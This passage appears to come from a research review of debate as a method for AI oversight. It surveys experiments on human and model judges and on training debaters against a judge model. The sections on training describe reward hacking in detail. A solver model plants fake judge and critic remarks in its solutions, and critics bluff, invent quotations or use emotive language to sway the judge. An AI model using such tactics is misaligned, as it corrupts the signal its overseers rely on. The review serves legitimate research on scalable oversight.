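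The protocol requires computation as well as human time. The theorem's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. Each additional subclaim multiplies that factor by eight, so with ten subclaims it is about a billion.

### Problems that remain

The protocol rejects some true arguments. One wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so a long proof is usually unstable even when Alice knows that every step is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody knows how many practical questions have stable arguments.

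Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in a blog post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples in her original post or should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano had described was how to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones.

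The theorem also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof's method for constructing it requires the correct answers, so developers can't use it, and training would have to find a similar strategy another way. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried such training with small Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages of text. Larger language models stood in for the human at the end of each debate. The estimator's probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate, and the prover barely changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

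Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training, and don't regard it as a refutation. The experiment is weak evidence even about learnability, since models that can't divide a claim into relevant parts can't really play the game. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on labels from the larger models instead of on the game's rewards, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

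Finally, the theorem treats the human answer in the last round as correct. Because Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, she can lead the debate to a question that people consistently get wrong. If Bob gives the true probability, he loses when the person errs. If he predicts the person's mistake, his estimate may contradict his other probabilities, and Alice benefits from the contradiction. UK AISI therefore lists solving obfuscated arguments and getting good human input as separate requirements.

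## How well people judge debates in limited time

Every protocol that narrows a dispute still needs someone to settle it, usually within minutes. In experiments, human judges' accuracy has ranged from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to almost 90 percent. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the debaters could show the judges.

### Physics questions and hidden stories

In their 2019 debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues wanted people who could not answer the physics questions on their own to reach the right verdict more than 90 percent of the time, in at most ten minutes per debate. Obfuscated arguments put that target in doubt, because a judge who faced one could not count on being right even with more time.

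In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage did no better with the arguments than without them, although short extracts chosen by other people did help. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments and still found no improvement.

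Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with similar questions. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, while the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they chose. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Nineteen people, most of them from a university debating team, took turns debating and judging, and all nineteen learned the right answer after each session.

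| Setting | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Bits per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| Consultancy by a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| Consultancy by GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 |

In consultancy, the single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. If human debate and human consultancy were equally good, a gap of at least ten points between them would arise about 4 times in 100. Debate and consultancy showed no clear difference with GPT-4, partly because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 as consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

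The last column measures how far each round moved the judge's stated probability toward the truth. A judge who goes from 50 to 90 percent on the right answer gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, while one who goes from 50 to 10 percent loses 2.3 bits. Because confident mistakes lose so many bits, judges in consultancy could be right three times out of four and still gain almost nothing. Judges were better calibrated in human debate (their stated confidence was closer to their accuracy), but they were still overconfident at the top of the scale. When they claimed at least 95 percent confidence, they were right 88 percent of the time.

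Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again with stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were 88 percent accurate after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. The best results by 2024 came close to OpenAI's accuracy target, but on questions that a person could have answered by reading the story.

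### Debates about things people already believe

Judges in these story experiments usually began with no opinion, but judges of real disputes often have one. Two studies from October 2026 tested judges under harder conditions. Both recruited members of the public online and had each person judge one debate between language models.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Judges first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. They then chose between two specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the supersonic example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded exploratory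 research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific claims, each writing three statements of up to 100 words. The debater with the true claim could point out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976, and its opponent could reply that nobody can ban something that doesn't work. Afterward the judges chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges held the false general belief.

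In consultancy, one copy of the model argued for one claim and the judge asked it questions over three rounds. Two other groups read a debate and gave a verdict before a discussion, so their first verdicts also show the effect of debate.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
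| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The researchers emphasize the second row, which shows a statistically significant gain of 16 points. But that group started below chance, perhaps by bad luck, and its final score of 53 right out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Combining the three debate groups gives a firmer result: 157 of 324 judges were right before the debate and 190 afterward, a rise from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. During the debate, 58 judges switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. The true gain is therefore probably closer to 10 points than 16.

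Consultancy barely changed judges' accuracy but raised their average confidence from 57 to 73. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68 in the debate-only group. An unopposed expert therefore mostly made people surer of whatever they concluded. But only 80 judges took part in consultancy, so the difference in final accuracy between consultancy and debate could be due to chance.

Judges' prior beliefs still affected their accuracy after the debates. In the debate-only group, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent among judges who held the false general belief and from 62 to 70 percent among those who held the true one. Judges with the false belief improved more, but their accuracy stayed below 50 percent in this and every other condition. Another 89 judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. They were right 58 percent of the time, which was too close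 to chance to show that the correction carried over to the related claim.

The researchers wrote the claims themselves and did not have specialists check them. Some are open to argument. For example, they counted as true the claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but a judge who took "organs" to mean complete, working ones could reasonably disagree.

### More judges and more discussion

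The same experiment tested several ways to get a better verdict from a group. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3 percent of the time. If individual judges are right 58.6 percent of the time and err independently, a majority of three should be right about 63 percent of the time. The majority vote's accuracy fits that prediction, but 72 groups are too few to rule out substantial shared error.

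Judges' confidence helped identify accurate verdicts. Across the debate-only group and the group that went on to talk with other people, accuracy was 61.3 percent overall, but it was 75 percent among the 27.6 percent of judges whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100. By the usual formula, each verdict in the whole set carries 0.037 bits, while each confident verdict carries 0.19. Keeping only the confident verdicts would yield 0.052 bits per judge, including the judges whose verdicts were discarded, which is more than treating all verdicts alike. A confidence rating takes a few seconds to give.

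Discussion took much more time and did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the protocol that combined human and machine judges, one person joined two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave one model the true general belief and the other the false one, and each argued for the matching claim. Participants were not told who or what they were talking to, and contributions were limited to 50 words each. Human accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a difference chance could easily explain, and confidence again rose by about five points. After the discussion, accuracy fell from 99 to 88 percent for the model with the true belief and from 33 to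 24 percent for the model with the false belief.

Language models judging alone also gained less from debate than people did. When the researchers gave them no artificial beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop might be due to chance. These models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had less room to improve. The human result is therefore weak evidence of how a judge model will respond to the same arguments.

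### Rhetoric that moves judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked how easily style can sway a verdict. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect chosen because many earlier readers had thought them guilty. Each debater spoke three times. Both had the whole story and had to stick to its facts, but the judge saw only the debate.

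In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical technique in its argument and rebuttal. Liu and colleagues assigned each technique equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, so they could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift toward that debater, in percentage points | 95% interval |
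|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Used more words and an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts in its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or professional language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a reasoning error such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect is statistically significant. The study had 369 judges, about 75 for each technique, which is too few to show that any single technique works or that one works better than another.

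The 8.6 points are half of a 17.2-point difference. When the first speaker used a technique, 66.9 percent of judges sided with that speaker, compared with only 49.7 percent when the second speaker used one. The figure for debates where neither speaker used a technique should fall between these two, but it was 70.8 percent. Only 72 people judged those debates, so that figure could easily be off by ten points. The data therefore can't show how much a given speaker gains by using a technique instead of plain speech.

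Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to people. They kept a version only if it moved at least one of six language models toward the side using the technique and moved none away. The result therefore describes techniques selected for their effectiveness, which makes it more relevant to training, where debaters would search for whatever wins. Debaters could search much harder in a long training run than this screening did.

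Accuracy was low with or without the techniques. The published results add up to 190 of 369 judges (51.5 percent) finding the culprit. In debates without the techniques, 37 of 72 did. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the low accuracy, because everyone was promised a bonus for the right answer, and the analysis excluded 29 people who read faster than 400 words a minute and two who couldn't recall what the story was about.

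Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could just as well mean that the stories where it spoke first were easier. The main result doesn't have this problem, because the study used every technique on both sides of every story.

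In one of the stories, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. A guest named Fiona has sharp heels that leave dents in the thick carpet, and a colonel has a baggy suit with large pockets. Fiona took the necklace, and the dents are the clue. Both debaters could mention all of these facts, and the judge had to decide which one mattered. Of the 34 judges who explained their choice by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Several of those 16 reasoned that the colonel's pockets gave him the opportunity.

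Few judges recognized the techniques. About 55 percent said they noticed biased argument when a technique was present, but 49 percent said so when none was. Of the 30 percent who correctly named the side using a technique, 48 percent voted for that side, compared with 63 percent of the other judges, but they were no better at identifying the culprit. Judges who distrust a debater's style may only be replacing one irrelevant reason for their vote with another. Experience in judging debates did not reliably protect judges from the techniques either.

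### How far the two studies conflict

The main findings of the two papers are compatible, although their titles seem to contradict each other. One study compared people's answers before and after a debate, and the other compared debates with and without rhetorical techniques. Debate can correct more errors than it causes and still reward a debater for talking longer. Liu and colleagues did not run a consultancy condition, so their results can't show whether an opponent makes judges more or less vulnerable to rhetoric. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had no training in exploiting human judges.

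Debate improved accuracy by about ten points in one study, and rhetoric moved verdicts by about nine in the other. If a dishonest debater could gain the same nine points in a debate about science, and the honest debater didn't use similar rhetoric, a judge who was right 58.6 percent of the time would drop to about 50 percent. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different questions, but it shows how little margin there is at these levels of accuracy. Through self-play, both debaters might learn the same techniques and cancel each other out, but some of the verdicts used in training would still have gone toward teaching them to be long-winded.

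The findings conflict on whether more confident judges are more accurate. More confident judges were right more often about the science claims. In the detective debates, judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were somewhat more likely to have sided with the debater using a technique. A developer who kept only confident verdicts would have improved accuracy only in the science experiment.

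The kind of question probably explains much of this. In a debate about supersonic aircraft, the judge can learn a fact that nearly settles the question, such as Concorde's passenger service, and then has good reason to feel sure. In the detective debates, both sides accepted the same facts but disagreed about what they meant, so a confident judge might only have found one interpretation appealing. The reading experiments also fit this explanation, since Parrish and colleagues' judges benefited from extracts but not from arguments, and Michael and colleagues' judges had genuine quotations to rely on.

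### Accuracy and time converted into bits per hour

Comparing the experiments by human feedback bandwidth requires knowing how long each verdict took as well as how accurate the verdicts were. A dash marks a missing judging time. Because some times are missing, the last column assumes ten minutes for everyone, including each member of a group of three.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Bits per verdict | Minutes per verdict | Bits per hour at ten minutes per judge |
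|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues, target | 90% | 0.53 | 10 (limit) | 3.2 |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 88% | 0.47 | — | 2.8 |
| Michael and colleagues, debate between people | 84% | 0.37 | — | 2.2 |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy by a person | 74% | 0.17 | — | 1.0 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three debate groups | 58.6% | 0.02 | — | 0.1 |
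| The same study, weighted vote of three | 65.3% | 0.07 | — | 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, all debates | 51.5% | less than 0.001 | — | less than 0.01 |

The only time listed in the table is a limit that experimenters set in advance. Liu and colleagues planned 15-minute sessions, but these included instructions, a practice debate and questionnaires. Their software also made judges spend at least 61 to 83 seconds on the main debate, depending on its length, though judges may have taken longer.

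Even without measured times, we can estimate how quickly judges would have to decide to match the OpenAI target's 3.2 bits an hour. Michael and colleagues' judges would have to take about seven minutes per debate, which is plausible for sessions that averaged roughly 1,000 words. The judges of the science claims would have to decide in about 24 seconds. Their debates ran to as many as 600 words, which take a minute and a half to read even at 400 words a minute, so no realistic saving of time could make up for their lower accuracy.

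The table suggests that accuracy matters more than the number of verdicts. Going from 58.6 to 84 percent accuracy multiplies the information in a verdict by about 17, while judging twice as fast only doubles the information per hour. The figures also overstate the information in the verdicts if some of the judges' errors are systematic, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest.

Differences between the judges may explain part of the gap between the rows. The participants in Michael and colleagues' study judged many debates, learned the correct answer after each one and competed on a leaderboard. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and the top half of the judges were each right at least 90 percent of the time. The online volunteers in the 2026 studies judged one debate each. Nobody has tested practised judges on the science claims or the detective stories, so it isn't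 clear how much practice would help with those tasks.

### Whether extra minutes are worth it

Michael and colleagues penalized judges for taking more time. A judge's score was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 bits for every additional round. Debates between people added an average of 0.09 bits per round, more than the penalty, while consultancies, which have no opponent, added only 0.01. An extra round was therefore reasonable in a debate but a poor choice in a consultancy, although these averages don't measure the value of the last round.

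Michael and colleagues analyzed the mistakes judges made in about 24 of the 154 human debates. In a quarter of those debates, judges had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 percent, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations. At best, this rule would have corrected all eight of these mistakes without causing new ones, raising accuracy from 84 to about 90 percent. It would have added time only to debates that were about to end early.

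More time doesn't help by itself. The second round in Parrish and colleagues' experiment made no difference, and neither did ten minutes of discussion among people who had all read the same debate. Human consultancies lasted longer than debates and ended in more errors. Extra time seems to help when it gives the judge something new, such as a reply to the argument they were about to accept.

Questions from the judge are a weak substitute for an opponent. Judges in both consultancy experiments could ask whatever they liked, yet in 52 percent of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge who doesn't know what is in the story doesn't know what to ask for, but an opposing debater does. Questions might still be useful within a debate, for instance to get both sides to discuss a point that neither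 has addressed. Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions in every debate, so they had no debates without questions for comparison.

### Withheld text and missing expertise

To study judges who know less than the debaters, most of these experiments withheld information from the judges. Michael and colleagues hid the story being debated, and the average debate revealed 3.5 percent of it. Liu and colleagues also hid theirs. The judges of the science claims could have settled many of them with a quick search, but they had to promise not to look anything up.

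A judge can close a gap of this kind by reading the right sentence. A 5,000-word story takes 12 to 25 minutes to read at ordinary speed, and a judge who had read it would usually not need a debate. A judge who lacks expertise, by contrast, could have every document and unlimited time and still be unable to tell whether a proof is valid or an experiment is well designed. A debater can't settle such a question by quoting a passage, and software can't mark an inference as valid the way it marks a quotation as genuine.

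The experiments on hidden stories are therefore most informative about work that is too long to read but not too hard to understand, such as finding the one relevant email among thousands. An accuracy of 84 to 88 percent is encouraging for that kind of work. The OpenAI physics debates came closer to testing a real gap in expertise, because the judges could see the whole question but couldn't answer it, and those were the debates in which obfuscated arguments appeared.

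The comparison may be unfair to debate because a developer who needed verdicts on security audits would hire people who know something about security, not members of the public. There would still be a gap between these judges and the debaters, but it would be narrower than in the physics trials. None of these experiments measured how accurate specialists are when they judge arguments slightly beyond their own ability, or how many minutes they need.

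## What happens when debaters are trained against a judge model

Most of the experiments with human judges used debaters that had not been trained to persuade those judges. Debaters trained against a judge model, by contrast, get slightly better at winning its votes with every update, and the model may judge hundreds of thousands of debates in one run. Anyone who wants to replace human verdicts with a judge model's needs to know whether the model can still tell correct answers from incorrect ones near the end of that run.

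### Reward hacking and how to measure it

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. It is easy to miss because the reward rises as it would if training were going well. To detect it, researchers use tasks with known answers, keep those answers out of training, and compare them with the judge's verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues count four outcomes: correct solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and wrong solutions that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN). They combine these in the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

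MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. They treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct, both before and after it learns to flatter the judge:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 54 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
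| Wrong solutions accepted | 12 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Verdicts that are right | 82% | 65% |
| MCC | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The reward has risen by 27 points although the solutions are no better. The MCC also falls in the opposite case, when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct work.

### Debate against a frozen judge

The first attempts to train debaters used questions about stories the judge couldn't read. An attempt in 2023 showed no significant gain in the judge's accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported an improvement. In both experiments the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the results can't show whether training leads a system to give better answers of its own. Hiding the story also made debate look stronger. Debate's advantage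 over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see everything the debaters see, according to the survey of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed both limitations in their August 2026 experiment. Their problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and the judge saw each problem in full. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge was not trained during the run.

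They compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge read Alice's solution and voted on whether her final answer was correct. In debate, the judge also read Bob's critique. In the third, a program checked her answer against the answer key, which gives an approximate upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
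|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Replacing the answer key with a judge cost 4.67 percentage points in the baseline, before rounding, and debate won back 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

The 45 percent figure is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the share between about 15 and 75 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because the intervals treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The upper limit also comes from a single training run.

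The results after the peak matter more. In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. With debate, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues could find the peak of each run because they had the answers. A developer training a model to do open-ended research wouldn't know when to stop, so lasting gains are more useful than brief ones.

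They also tested whether the debaters were cycling through strategies instead of improving, as Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. They matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Alice improved for about the first 40 percent of training and Bob for about the first 25 percent, and neither showed clear signs of cycling.

### How solvers and critics learned to win

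When trained without an opponent, Alice learned to write the judge's opinion for it by adding comments to her solutions that posed as remarks by the judge or by Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained these fake remarks by the time training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one published example, the judge accepted Alice's wrong answer to a problem about a secretary's in-tray. During the day a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters are typed after lunch. Alice answered 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, but she wrongly assumed that letter 9 always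 comes first after lunch. If k of the earlier letters remain, letter 9 may come before, between or after them, or may already be done, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over every set of remaining letters gives the correct answer, 704. Alice followed her solution with made-up statements from Bob, who could find no flaws, and from the judge, who found the logic clean.

Alice didn't develop these habits when she faced a real Bob, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which the judge often found convincing, and to quibble over the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the votes. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost.

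Rewards overrode instructions for Alice too. When Kenton and colleagues told her to give wrong answers, she did at first, but then went back to solving the problems because that was the easier way to win. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary runs. They call this a mild test because a model that had acquired a bad aim through training might not drop it so easily.

Another result helps explain why the tricks spread. Models rewarded using the answer key scored much higher on the problems they had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller for models rewarded by a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a mathematical skill applies to particular problems, while a debater that finds a weakness in the judge on a few questions may be able to exploit it on all of them.

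### Limits on the critic's words

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will probably end this way unless developers restrict the players.

Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and each word over the limit increased his penalty. All three limits kept the game balanced, and peak accuracy was similar. At 150 words, Bob turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy held steady.

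A short critique can be enough when one error is decisive. In one debate, Alice found the smallest value of an expression by assuming that a sum could be as low as about 3.62. Bob needed fewer than 100 words to explain that at this value the underlying equation has only one real solution instead of the three the problem requires. But some errors take longer to explain, and the length limit then prevents a critic who is right from making the case. Kenton and colleagues consider finding a less restrictive way to balance the game an important unsolved problem.

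Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice number her steps and keep them short lowered her peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking than in the baseline.

### Extra rounds for a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, adding a rebuttal, a third turn in which Alice answered Bob's critique, clearly helped. The MCC held up best with the rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither, and accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal brought Alice to nearly the same accuracy as training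 with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, rebuttals did not help the ordinary judge.

The debates were less impressive than the accuracy results. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. Her rebuttals seem to have worked mainly by getting the judge to recheck the mathematics, which undid some of the damage from Bob's bluffing.

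Studies that don't train the debaters give mixed results on whether extra rounds help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect on the judge, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Those judges could still reason at length, so the result is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' finding for their ordinary judge.

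The critic's opening mostly kept judges from accepting wrong answers. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. Accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake because it rewards the system for bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

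That paper and another by the same researchers differ slightly on when a critic helps. The former attributes the benefit to the critic's advantage over the judge and finds that the judge's own ability doesn't predict the result. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead emphasizes a minimum level of capability in the judge. A threshold fits the results on programming tasks, where debate helped the judge that could solve 65 percent of the problems by itself, but not those that could solve 59 or 52 percent. On logic puzzles, however, debate helped a judge that could solve only 12.5 percent. If there is a threshold, it must concern something more general than skill at the task, such as the habit of checking what a critic claims. Five pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

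### When the critic beats the judge

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the critic won. It learned to use strong, emotive language to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate. In a four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

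| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard for the debaters at the start | Mostly within the debaters' reach |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Stayed reliable for longer | Became much less reliable |

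Kenton and colleagues stress the third row. Their debaters still had mathematics to learn, whereas the other team's could already solve most of the problems, so that team had to limit how long they could think. The length of the critiques may matter just as much. The other team's critic could write several times as much, and Kenton and colleagues' critic took over in the same way before they limited its words. Speaking last can't explain the difference, because Bob also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

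In the concurrent experiment, the solver kept improving while the judge got worse, and with the weaker judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. This is possible because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic influences a judge so that it accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, the judge gets only 35 verdicts right. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, wrote in 2026 that the signal only has to be informative on average.

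Training against the compromised judge takes more verdicts because its signal is weaker. The first judge in this section's example accepted 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, measuring a correct answer's advantage with the same relative precision takes about 11 times as many verdicts from the compromised judge. A machine could supply them at little cost, but an elevenfold increase in human verdicts would probably end the project.

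Kenton and colleagues found a further obstacle when they trained Bob with the answer key. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether Alice was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict was too hard to change. A critic that knows the right answer may therefore still need many verdicts to learn how to convey it to the judge.

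### Whether the critic needs training

Training both players takes more verdicts than training one, so it would save work if an untrained critic were good enough. Arcadia Alignment studied this without training any model. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a judge score every resulting debate. They could then simulate better players by picking high-scoring moves more often, a method known as best-of-n. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, and a player draws n at random (with repeats allowed) and keeps the best, it picks that solution with probability

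(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest comes up 2 percent of the time when n = 1 and 18 percent when n = 10.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the main judge. On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This reward hacking occurred without any training. Adding a critic removed the effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, the judge's score was a good indicator of correctness even without a critic. On formal proofs, rebuttals lowered accuracy, and giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

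A stronger critic had no measurable effect on accuracy in any of the three domains. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because their preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs with no critic. Neither result is decisive. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests, too few to detect small gains from a better critic. Best-of-n also treats each question separately, so a solver can't discover a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, as a trained solver might do to beat a critic that never changes.

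One of the published debates shows how little a judge may check. A program was supposed to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. In the simplest case where it fails, the walk starts in the middle of a line of three points and has to reach both ends. The program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and so found no error in this case, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59 percent. A stronger critique gave 4 and called the formula broken, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct average is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first end, one step back, and three more, on average, to reach the other end. The program was wrong, as the stronger critique claimed, but the calculation offered as proof was wrong too. The judge had to answer in a single word, so it could not write out the calculation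 to check it.

### How many verdicts the machines gave

In a training step that uses Q problems and tries k versions of a turn on each, the judge casts 8 × k × Q votes. Nobody outside the team can calculate the total number of judgments, because Kenton and colleagues describe their runs in percentages of total training and don't publish the number of steps or the number of problems in each.

The concurrent experiment can be used to estimate how long people would take to replace the judge model. Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates on each, so a run of 100 steps requires 51,200 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, people would need about 8,500 hours. If eight people voted on every debate, to match the eight votes that Kenton and colleagues' judge cast, they would need about 68,000 hours in total. The experiment was small, the debaters could already solve most of the problems,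 and training them for 100 steps cost about $250.

Best-of-n does not reduce the number of verdicts needed. Arcadia Alignment's judge scored 50,000 complete debates for a single question, for about $3. A person would need more than 8,000 hours to score them.

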